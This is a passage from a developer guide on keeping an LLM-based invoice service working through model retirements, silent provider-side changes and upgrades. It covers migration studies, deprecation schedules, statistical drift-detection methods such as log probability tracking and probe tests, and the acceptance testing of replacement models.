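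Kim's method probably missed many of the developers who moved in good time. It could find only commits that named the old model, so it missed teams that changed a setting outside their code. It also excluded commits made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so it missed teams that upgraded routinely, months ahead. The search terms included an error message, which favours repairs. Companies that run paid services in private code may also watch retirement dates more closely than open-source developers do.

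There is good evidence, however, that retirements find many developers unprepared. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1), the number of fixes was 25 times the weekly average for the previous eight weeks. So many developers probably made fixes that week because their software had just stopped working.

### What a late migration involves

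In 94% of the migrations, developers edited source code, and in 26% they had to change the identifier in three or more files. Kim concludes that these projects had hard-coded the model's name. Kim may be slightly overstating the problem, because some programs keep all their settings in a source file, and changing one line there is easy.

The amount of work depended on the type of application. The figures below are medians:

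| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added | Share after shutdown, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents and tools | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieval (searches documents before answering) | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The fine-tuned row is based on only 62 commits, and Kim inferred the type of application from the code that changed. Among commits selected as genuine migrations using the two readers' labels, the last three types all took 224 to 411 lines, so the differences among them are less certain than the gap between them and the first type. The invoice service only sends prompts, so its builder could expect to change a few lines. The line counts exclude testing time, which is likely to be most of the work for a service that schedules payments.

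Some projects used an abstraction layer, software that lets a program call models from several providers in the same way. A layer makes a model easier to replace, but someone still has to notice that it needs replacing, and 70% of migrations in projects that already had a layer were late.

About 8% of the genuine migrations in the sample, 14 out of 180, followed a silent failure. The program had caught the error from the retired model and continued with an apology, an empty result or a default answer. One application for identifying dog breeds told every user that their dog was a golden retriever. In the invoice service, similar code might record an invoice total of zero when a request failed, and the error could go unnoticed until an unpaid supplier complained.

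Pinning itself seems to have caused few of the failures. The readers agreed that developers had blamed a dated snapshot in 6 of 118 genuine migrations. The true number is probably higher, because the readers agreed less often on this question than on the others.

### Finding every call and watching its date

The first step is to list every place where the software calls a model. A search of the code will find most of them, but it can miss model names stored in a database, an Azure deployment or a script on somebody's laptop. The provider's usage records can show calls that the search missed. Anthropic, for instance, lets customers export usage by API key and model. The export should go back far enough to include rare jobs, such as a year-end check of supplier accounts.

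For each call, the builder should record the identifier, the host and region, the person responsible, and the retirement date or "not sooner than" date. The builder should also move any hard-coded identifiers into the configuration settings.

A program can then check those settings against the published dates. Kim recommends running this check in the automated build, which assembles and tests the software after each change, and making the build fail before the model's shutdown date. But a stable service may go months without a build, so the check should also run on a daily schedule. For the invoice service, it could send a warning 120 days before the shutdown date and block new releases from 90 days before.

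Programs can read OpenAI's shutdown dates from its list of models (`GET /v1/models`), which now has an optional `shutdown_date` field. According to OpenAI's *List models*, the field contains a date, or null if the company hasn't announced one. A null therefore doesn't mean the model is safe for six months. Developers had asked for something like this. In *Model status uncertainty in modelsList API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, PranavRamalingam complained that the list gave no way to tell active models from deprecated ones.

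Other providers need slightly different checks:

- **Azure:** Microsoft's API uses "Deprecating" for a model that its documentation calls deprecated, and "Deprecated" for one that has already retired. The program should read the retirement date as well as the status.
- **Bedrock:** The status can vary by region, so the program has to ask about the region that the service uses.
- **Oracle's cloud:** Once a model is deprecated, every response includes a header with its retirement date, as described in Oracle's *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025). The program should log this header and raise an alert when it appears.
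- **Claude models on Anthropic's API:** endoflife.date offers the dates as a data file and a calendar feed. It treats "not sooner than" dates as end dates, however, and lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as having lost support in October, so an alert from this source needs checking against Anthropic's own page.

Providers' retirement lists sometimes contain mistakes. In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a long list of coming shutdowns. *Deprecation notice*, the forum thread that reproduces the email, includes a correction saying that an embeddings model on the list was not being deprecated. One developer in the thread pointed out that the email listed the alias `gpt-4-turbo` but not the snapshot behind it. The email also listed a text-to-speech snapshot from March 2025. OpenAI's August page listed that snapshot as shut down on 23 July, but the current page lists it as usable until 6 January 2027.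 An automated check should look for both the alias and the snapshot, and a person should read the announcement before acting on it.

Emails are useful as a second warning, but they can go to the wrong person. Kim notes that a notice sent to the account that created the API key won't help if that account belongs to a contractor who has left. Microsoft emails subscription owners. Anthropic tells customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to look up the dates rather than rely on an email. The account's contact address should be a mailbox that several people read.

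Finally, the service should fail visibly if nobody acts on these warnings. A request to a retired model returns error 404 on Anthropic's API and 410 on Azure. Retrying won't help, so the service should stop calling the model, keep the unprocessed invoices in a queue and alert whoever is on duty. It should never pass an invoice with missing fields to the accounting program. The builder can test this by putting an invented model name into a test copy of the service and checking that the alert arrives. The test won't cover a host that redirects old names, as Google did with Gemini 3.7 Flash, because the service would receive no error.

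### Counting back from the retirement date

Suppose the invoice service uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has promised not to retire before 17 February 2027. If Anthropic retired it on that day, it could wait until 19 December to say so. Suppose also that the builder needs two weeks to test possible replacements, two weeks to adjust the prompt and code, two weeks for a staged rollout and two weeks in reserve. The schedule would be:

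| Date | Days left | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 19 December 2026 | 60 | Last day for Anthropic to give notice |
| Wednesday 23 December | 56 | Testing of replacements begins |
| Wednesday 6 January 2027 | 42 | Changes to the prompt and code begin |
| Wednesday 20 January | 28 | Staged rollout begins |
| Wednesday 3 February | 14 | All invoices go to the new model, with the old one available as a fallback |
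| Wednesday 17 February | 0 | Earliest retirement |

The work fits into the notice period with four days to spare, but only if the team tests models over Christmas. If everyone is away from 21 December to 3 January, the work takes ten weeks and has to start on 9 December, ten days before the notice might arrive. The builder should set the start date by counting back from the "not sooner than" date, whether or not Anthropic has announced anything.

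Starting early can mean testing a replacement before a better one appears, since Anthropic may keep Sonnet 4.6 for months after February. In August 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for GPT-5 mini, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Terra instead. A builder who had already tested GPT-5.6 Terra would have had to decide whether to test again. Usually there would be no need, since OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-5.6 Terra. Even so, for a service that pays 10,000 invoices a day, an unnecessary round of tests does much less harm than a missed deadline.

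The same ten weeks of work would fit easily into OpenAI's usual six months. The 92 days given for GPT-4o would leave the builder about three weeks to spare. Bedrock's 45 days' notice and DigitalOcean's 14 would both be too short. A builder who pins a model on those terms needs a tested replacement ready at all times, or must accept that the service may stop.

### Paying for more time

A builder who can't switch models before the shutdown date may be able to buy an extension. OpenAI says some developers can arrange dedicated capacity (machines reserved for them) after that date through its sales team. Amazon allows a customer to make a private arrangement with the model's developer. Neither option is guaranteed, so the builder would need a written agreement before relying on either.

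For older models on Bedrock, the notice period ends with at least three months of "public extended access", during which the model's developer can raise the price. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post that cites Amazon's price list, gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At that rate, the invoice service would pay $165 a day. It could afford this for a few weeks if the replacement model keeps confusing issue dates with delivery dates, but three months would cost about $15,000.

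*Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes Google Cloud's Extended Lifecycle Access. The customer who posted it had an application that had to process its data in Canada, but the recommended replacements for Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be available only through global, US and EU endpoints. More time might have solved the problem, since Google added Canadian processing for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 9 November 2026. A builder with similar requirements should check where a replacement runs before spending two weeks testing it.

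Providers sometimes postpone a retirement for all customers. In September 2026, 18 days before Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was due to retire on 2 October, Google Cloud moved the date to 15 March 2027. The extension helped only customers who had not yet migrated, and they were lucky to get it.

Switching to another host that still offers the same snapshot can also give a builder more time. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026, but Amazon Bedrock will keep it until 8 April 2027. The builder has to prepare early, though. Amazon closed the model to new customers on 8 October, eight days after Anthropic announced the retirement, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. To keep a second host as a fallback for the invoice service, the builder should open an account there while the model is still active and run a few test invoices through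 the model every week.

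## Detecting a change behind an unchanged model name

The builder of the invoice service has pinned a snapshot and knows how soon the provider might retire it. The service's answers could still change before then, because the provider can alter the serving stack or redirect the snapshot's name to another model. Requests usually still succeed in both cases, so checking for error codes isn't enough to detect the change.

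### Two changes that providers confirmed

Developers could call `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` from 4 April 2025. On 6 May, Google redirected that name to a newer version, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. Google's announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), told developers that "no action is required to use the improved model". On 26 June, Google redirected both names to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. A program that kept the March name in its settings therefore ran on three versions in under three months.

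The May redirect was not a silent update as defined here, because Google published the version and the date. But Google announced the change only on the day it happened, which left no time for testing, and a builder who had chosen a dated name to avoid surprises had little reason to read announcements. A developer in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* called the redirect silent and said that only Google's Vertex cloud service was unaffected.

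Another developer checked the `modelVersion` field of Google's responses for the redirect and reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that it still gave the March version. Someone explained in a reply that the developer was calling the free experimental model, whereas Google had redirected only the paid preview. The field is worth logging with every invoice. A new value is strong evidence of a change, but an old value is only weak evidence that the model is the same, because the provider fills in the field itself.

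Google now redirects stable names too, as it did with Gemini 3.7 Flash. On 18 September 2026 it told developers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice, but it deprecated two of them 45 days later. Since 1 December, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to `gemini-3.8-flash`, and requests for `gemini-2.5-flash` to `gemini-3.5-flash-lite`, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's changelog. The newer models have their own prices, and some programs now get errors because these models reject some older settings. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) notes that mobile apps are especially exposed, since each installed copy keeps the old name until its user updates the app. On Google Cloud, a request to a retired model typically returns a 404 error, which is much easier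 to notice than a redirect.

The second case involved faults in a serving stack. From 5 August to 4 September 2025, a bug lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Sonnet 4, affecting more requests from 29 August onward. Another bug, from 26 August to 5 September, affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on Anthropic's status page, lists the API among the affected services. In the report, Anthropic denies that it ever lowers quality on purpose to cope with demand.

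The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults from the company's later technical report. Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses too often. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that up to 16% of requests were misrouted. A full day at that rate would have sent 1,600 of the service's 10,000 invoices to the wrong servers. Anthropic opened an incident about degraded answers in early September, about four weeks after the first bug began, and published the dates of the first two bugs on 9 September. A builder's own daily checks might have revealed the problem sooner. Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it find the bugs.

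A better-known comparison, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, doesn't belong with these two examples because it used explicitly different versions of GPT-4, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. It found that the share of the model's code that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Chishti and colleagues cite this drop as having happened with no change of version.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

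A model's text can hide a change. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 90% to 70%, the model will still choose it most of the time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore designed a test that looks at the probabilities themselves, which they call log probability tracking. It works with any API that returns the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and it has four steps:

1. Send the same short prompt several times and ask for one token of output. The single letter "x" works almost as well as a longer prompt.
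2. For each reply, record the log probability of every token that the API lists, usually between 5 and 20 of them. This is the natural logarithm of the probability, so 50% becomes −0.69. If a reply leaves out a token that other replies list, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Average the values for each token.
4. Do the same in a later period, and compare the two sets of averages.

With *n* tokens, and with ā⁽¹⁾ᵢ and ā⁽²⁾ᵢ as the averages for token *i* in the two periods, the difference between the periods is:

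S = (1/n) Σᵢ |ā⁽¹⁾ᵢ − ā⁽²⁾ᵢ|

Suppose a builder sends "x" four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and the API lists two tokens:

| Token | Monday | Average | Tuesday | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "The" | −0.98, −1.00, −1.00, −1.02 | −1.00 | −0.78, −0.80, −0.80, −0.82 | −0.80 | 0.20 |

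S is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. The probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the builder needs to know how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. A permutation test estimates this by pooling all eight replies, dividing them at random into two groups of four, and calculating S again for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions in which S is at least as large as the one observed:

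p = (divisions with S ≥ 0.15) / (all divisions)

There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into a first and a second group of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped reach 0.15, so p is 2/70, or about 3%. At the usual 5% threshold, the builder would conclude that something had changed between Monday and Tuesday.

To test how sensitive log probability tracking is, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five open-weight models by training them further, adding random noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, and repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. At the GPT-4.1 prices the researchers used, hourly checks for a year would cost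 $0.14 with log probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions. Log probability tracking could reliably detect the deletion of one in every 1,024 weights.

The five models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact scores may not apply to the much larger models that companies sell. The method can also detect changes that would never alter an invoice.

### What hourly tracking found

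Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider. They sent requests every hour for more than four months in 2025, but followed the average endpoint for less than three months.

For this part, they compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the next 24, and counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the Monday and Tuesday example would not have counted. They did not use the permutation test because, with a 5% threshold, hourly tests of an unchanged endpoint would produce about 1.2 false alarms a day.

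| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
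| **Total** | **0.86** | **37** | **42.8** | **189** |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints. Two of the changes also appeared on a paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been 35 separate events.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because the researchers tracked more of them. They also changed more often. The seven providers in the table that seem to have supplied only open-weight endpoints had about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 0.3 for Azure, xAI and OpenAI. Published weights evidently don't guarantee a stable service when another company runs the model.

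OpenAI's zero is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that the company never changes a model behind a fixed name. If changes happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, which gives statisticians their "rule of three":

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / T = 3 / 6.9 ≈ 0.43 changes a year

So even if OpenAI had been making a large change to each endpoint about every two years, the study might still have found none. The true upper limit on the rate of change is probably higher, because one update to shared machines could affect many of the 19 endpoints at once, so they provide less information than 19 independent endpoints would.

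Azure's rate is even less certain, because two changes in 1.6 years are compatible with anything from about 0.15 to 4.5 a year. If Azure and OpenAI changed their endpoints equally often, there would be about a 4% chance that both changes would have been on Azure, so their rates may really differ. At least one of the two changes involved GPT-4o under a name without a date, so it could have been an ordinary version upgrade.

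Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't identify what caused a change. On one Chutes endpoint, the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer that would affect few applications.

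It could also miss a fault like Anthropic's. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average log probability moves by only 16% of the difference between the right and wrong servers. That difference would have to exceed 6 before S reached 1.0.

The main practical limit is access to probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. The study's ten providers do not include Anthropic or Google.

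### When the provider hides the probabilities

A second method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the replies. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied to begin the answer. At a temperature of 0, tiny rounding differences determine which token is chosen, so the same prompt sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the prompt gives the same token every time.

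To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each and keep five that produce different answers. They send each of these 50 times to record its usual mix of answers, and three times for every later check. The distance between the old mix *P* and the new one *Q* is half the sum of the differences in each token's share:

D = ½ Σₜ |P(t) − Q(t)|

If two tokens used to come up equally often and now only one does, D is 0.5. With three replies per prompt, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times by chance a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is not enough. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%.

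The researchers used this method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The changelog of the host Together AI confirms one of them, a redirect on 29 January 2026 from an old Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The overall rate would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, but the researchers had picked the cheapest endpoints for each model and provider, so it may not apply to the more expensive models.

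A later search for border inputs found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. The method also needs a temperature at or near 0, which is becoming harder to set. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from its October API version. Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. On two Bedrock endpoints, it kept the researchers from seeing the model's first token.

Model equality testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, works with ordinary random sampling. The tester collects longer responses to a set of prompts in two periods, then counts the positions at which pairs of responses differ. If the model is the same, responses from different periods should be about as similar as responses from the same period. The test statistic is:

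(average similarity within period 1) + (average similarity within period 2) − 2 × (average similarity between periods)

It should be close to zero for an unchanged model. In their 2026 comparison, Chauvin and colleagues got an AUC of 0.88 from a version of this test that would cost $67 a year to run hourly, while their own method reached 0.9 for $2.20. The saving matters to researchers who monitor hundreds of endpoints, but $67 is a small expense for a company that pays 10,000 invoices a day.

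### Daily tests with known invoices

A builder usually cares more about whether the model still reads invoices correctly than about whether it has changed. They can check this with probe prompts, a fixed set of requests that the program sends every day and whose correct answers are known. For the invoice service, the probes could be 100 old invoices whose fields somebody has checked by hand. The program should process them with the live prompt and settings, through the same account and region, and score the results by the rules the accounting program depends on.

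Chishti and colleagues recommend grouping such tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, so that an improvement in one group can't hide a failure in another. The invoice service might have separate groups for dates, totals, currencies and valid JSON. A wrong total matters more than a misspelled supplier name, so the limit for wrong totals should be stricter.

They tried their approach on 25 prompts with several Claude models, running each three to five times. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest a silent infrastructure change caused this, but the evidence is weak because they used Claude's website, which doesn't reveal exact versions, and had seen identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

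Suppose the service's 100 probes normally produce two failures a day. If each probe had the same 2% chance of failing, seven or more would fail on about one day in 250, so an alarm set at seven would go off by chance once or twice a year. If the failure rate rose to 10%, the alarm would have an 88% chance of going off on the first day. If it rose only to 4%, the alarm would take about nine days on average. In practice, a few difficult invoices probably cause most of the failures, which makes the daily count steadier than this calculation assumes. The builder can record two or three weeks of results and lower the alarm threshold if the count barely changes.

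The same numbers give a rough idea of how the probes would have performed during Anthropic's faults. With 16% of requests misrouted, about 16 probes a day would have gone to the wrong servers, and the alarm would have gone off if half of those had returned wrong answers. With 1% misrouted, only about one probe a day would have been affected, and the builder would not have noticed the fault.

Probes also reveal only the problems they reproduce. Willison (2026) highlights that one of the bugs in Anthropic's coding tool in spring 2026 began in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that always opened a new session would have missed it. For the invoice service, the probes should include long invoices, scans if customers send them, and several invoices with both an issue date and a delivery date. Invoices with two dates are rather like border inputs, because a small change in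 the model can switch the answer from one date to the other.

A hundred probes a day would add 1% to the service's bill, or about 6 cents a day with GPT-5.6 Luna and $2.75 with GPT-6 Astra. General benchmarks can cost more. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A customer's own tests can catch a redirect that the customer has overlooked. Vercel hosts web applications and resells access to models. In the forum thread *does vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, one of its customers suspected from benchmark results that it was no longer serving Gemini 3 Pro. Vercel confirmed that it had rerouted requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep customers' applications from going down.

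### Finding the cause

A day of bad results may have a cause other than the provider. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper on failures that ordinary monitoring misses, distinguishes provider updates from changes in the inputs and from the loss of quality that longer prompts can cause. A new supplier whose documents have an unusual layout could cause hundreds of errors in a day, and so could a prompt change by the service's own developers.

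Fixed probes help tell these apart, because their inputs never change. The builder should also keep a runnable copy of the previous release, with its old prompt and libraries, and test it with the same probes.

| Likely cause | Probes, current release | Probes, previous release | Live invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Failures mostly disappear when repeated | Normal | Normal |
| Change in inputs | Normal | Normal | Errors concentrated in certain suppliers, formats or lengths |
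| The service's own release | Worse | Normal | Worse from the time of the release |
| Change at the provider | Worse | Also worse | Worse, with no release to explain it |

The builder can check for random variation by sending each failed probe ten more times. If an invoice used to pass every time and now fails eight times out of ten, a real change is almost certainly the cause. If the invoice has always failed occasionally, the builder needs to compare its current failure rate with its past rate.

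When two things change at once, it is much harder to tell which one caused a decline in performance. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems that use AI, advises testing a new model and a new prompt separately before combining them. The same approach works in daily monitoring. If developers release a new prompt on the day that the provider updates its servers, they can run the previous release to measure how much of the decline came from the provider.

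If the probes suggest that the provider caused the change, its changelog and status page may explain it. It also helps to run the probes on the same snapshot at another host. If they fail on Anthropic's API but pass on Bedrock, the serving stack is a more likely cause than the weights. A failure on both is harder to interpret, since the two hosts could have made similar changes.

### Alarms for the invoice service

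The service can also learn from the 10,000 real invoices it already handles each day. Its program can check that each reply is valid JSON, that the date is plausible, and that the net amount and tax add up to the total. Suppose 50 invoices a day normally fail one of these checks. Chance would typically move that number by about seven, so 80 failures would be a clear warning. If the failure rate doubled to about 100 a day, the service would almost certainly get that warning the same day, whereas the probes might take over a week. But the service still needs the probes to catch errors that pass these checks, such as a reply that gives the delivery date, correctly formatted, instead of the issue date.

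These limits would be a reasonable start:

| What to watch | When to raise the alarm | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Model name in each response | Any value not seen before | Hold new payments and read the provider's changelog |
| Checks on live invoices | 80 failures in a day, if 50 is normal | Compare suppliers and formats with the same weekday last week |
| Daily probes | 7 failures out of 100, or one total that fails repeatedly after weeks of passing | Repeat the failures, then run the previous release |
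| Refusals and reply length | A refusal rate well above normal, or an average length that moves by 20% | Read a sample of the replies |
| Log probabilities or border inputs, where available | A difference that lasts for two days | Run the probes straight away |

Reply length is a particularly simple measure here because a dozen invoice fields take roughly the same number of tokens every day. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends tracking it for applications in general. A sudden increase might mean the model has started adding explanations around the JSON.

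The last alarm in the table detects changes that may not affect invoices, so it should mainly start an extra run of the probes and shouldn't wake anybody at night. The first three should stop automatic payments for the affected invoices until someone has looked at them. If the provider is responsible, the builder can send the invoices through the fallback host, as long as the probes pass there, and report the problem to the provider, including the times, the requests and the wrong answers.

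## Testing a replacement model before adopting it

The invoice service's pinned snapshot will eventually be retired, and the service will have to switch to another model. Before switching, the builder needs to know whether the replacement reads invoices as well as the old model does. They can check this with an acceptance test, which is a fixed set of requests and pass marks that the new model must meet. Benchmark scores aren't enough, because a model with a higher average may still fail on invoices that its predecessor read correctly.

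Few open-source developers seem to test a replacement model before adopting it. Kim found that 4.5% of the commit messages about retired models mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and that 11% of the code changes added a line that tests or evaluates something. The true share is probably higher, since developers can test a model without mentioning it in a commit.

### An early comparison of two snapshots

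In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems. They submitted the replies, unedited, to an online judge, which ran and tested the code. As mentioned earlier, the share that worked fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. A commentary, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the June version had only started adding text around its code, and that the researchers hadn't checked whether the code was right. The paper now includes that check. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version's code passed 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the March version. But the extra text would still have broken a program that ran the model's replies directly.

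In another of their tests, the newer version did better, partly because of how it formatted its output. A question-answering program built on GPT-4 got 1.2% of answers exactly right with the March version and 37.8% with the June version. In the researchers' example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form the program couldn't read.

The choice of test cases can also decide the result. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, using 500 of each. They drew the composites from all those in a range, including even numbers and multiples of five. The commentary used composites with no factor below 30, which are much harder to recognise, and concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. This is a reason for the invoice service to take its test cases from real traffic.

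### Why one run proves little

Because answers vary from run to run, the builder should run each invoice several times on both models and compare their counts of correct answers with Fisher's exact test. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good.

For example, the old model might read an invoice correctly in five runs out of five and the new model in two out of five. That makes seven right answers out of ten. With C(n, k) as the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability that chance would give five of the seven to the old model and two to the new one is:

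C(5, 5) × C(5, 2) / C(10, 7) = 10 / 120 ≈ 0.083

The opposite split is just as uneven, so the p-value is twice this, or 0.17. An apparent fall from 100% to 40% could easily be chance. With ten runs each, a smaller fall is stronger evidence:

| Runs per model | Old model right | New model right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
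| 10 | 10 | 7 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.03 |

With three runs, even a complete reversal doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Testing many invoices creates the opposite problem, because some will cross the threshold by chance. A test of 300 invoices could produce up to 15 false alarms on average. To identify them, the builder can run each flagged invoice another ten times on each model and judge it by the new runs alone.

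Repeated tests matter most for judging a model's performance on individual invoices. To estimate its overall error rate, the builder gains more from testing additional invoices once each than from retesting the same ones.

### What an average hides

In a study of toxic-comment detection with early OpenAI models, Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of predictions changed from right to wrong when they moved from one model to another. In 88% of cases where overall accuracy rose, at least one prediction still got worse. But they compared single answers at a temperature of 0, so some of those changes may have been random.

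Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, largely removed that uncertainty by asking each question 50 times. They measured three upgrades available to OpenAI customers: from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. OpenAI has released newer models since the paper appeared in August 2026. The 900 questions came from SuperGPQA (500 on graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (100 on olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (300 on following instructions that a program can check). The researchers collected 135,000 answers and changed only the model identifier in the requests.

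They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if it met two conditions:

- **Significance:** The difference passed Fisher's test, after a correction (the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure) designed to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings in each comparison.
- **Size:** The share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points.

To check this rule, they pooled the two models' answers to each question, divided them at random and repeated the whole analysis. In at least 95% of 1,000 such shuffles, the rule found no changes at all. With the real data it found changes in both directions every time:

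| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average, points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
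| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, the replacement model still did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. A builder who looked only at the average would have accepted all six upgrades.

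Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5 on IFBench mostly because of how it formatted its replies. The benchmark marks each reply twice. Strict marking takes the reply as it stands, while loose marking first removes some differences in surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, from 64.6% to 60.7%, but by only 0.04 points under loose marking. Sol followed about as many instructions as GPT-5.5, but 9.0% of its replies passed only under loose marking, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.5. The larger fall would apply to an accounting program that reads replies directly.

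These percentages probably don't carry over to invoices. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks where at least 35% of sampled questions got mixed results from at least one model. They rejected MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, because only 2 of 30 sampled questions got mixed results. Most printed invoices are probably more like MMLU-Pro questions, which models get right nearly every time, so a smaller share of invoices should get worse results. The researchers also used identifiers without dates, such as `gpt-5.4`, and tested the models one after another between 30 July and 13 August. If OpenAI changed something behind one of those names during that time, the change would affect the results.

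Xu and Wu also checked what a single answer from each model would have shown. Across all nine comparisons, there were 202 reliable regressions, and one randomly chosen pair of answers changed from right to wrong in 87 of them (43%). Only half of the 175 pairs that changed from right to wrong reflected reliable regressions. Xu and Wu give more weight to their finding that single answers detected none of the 457 reliable changes under their rule, but that result was inevitable because comparing one answer with one answer always gives a p-value of 1.

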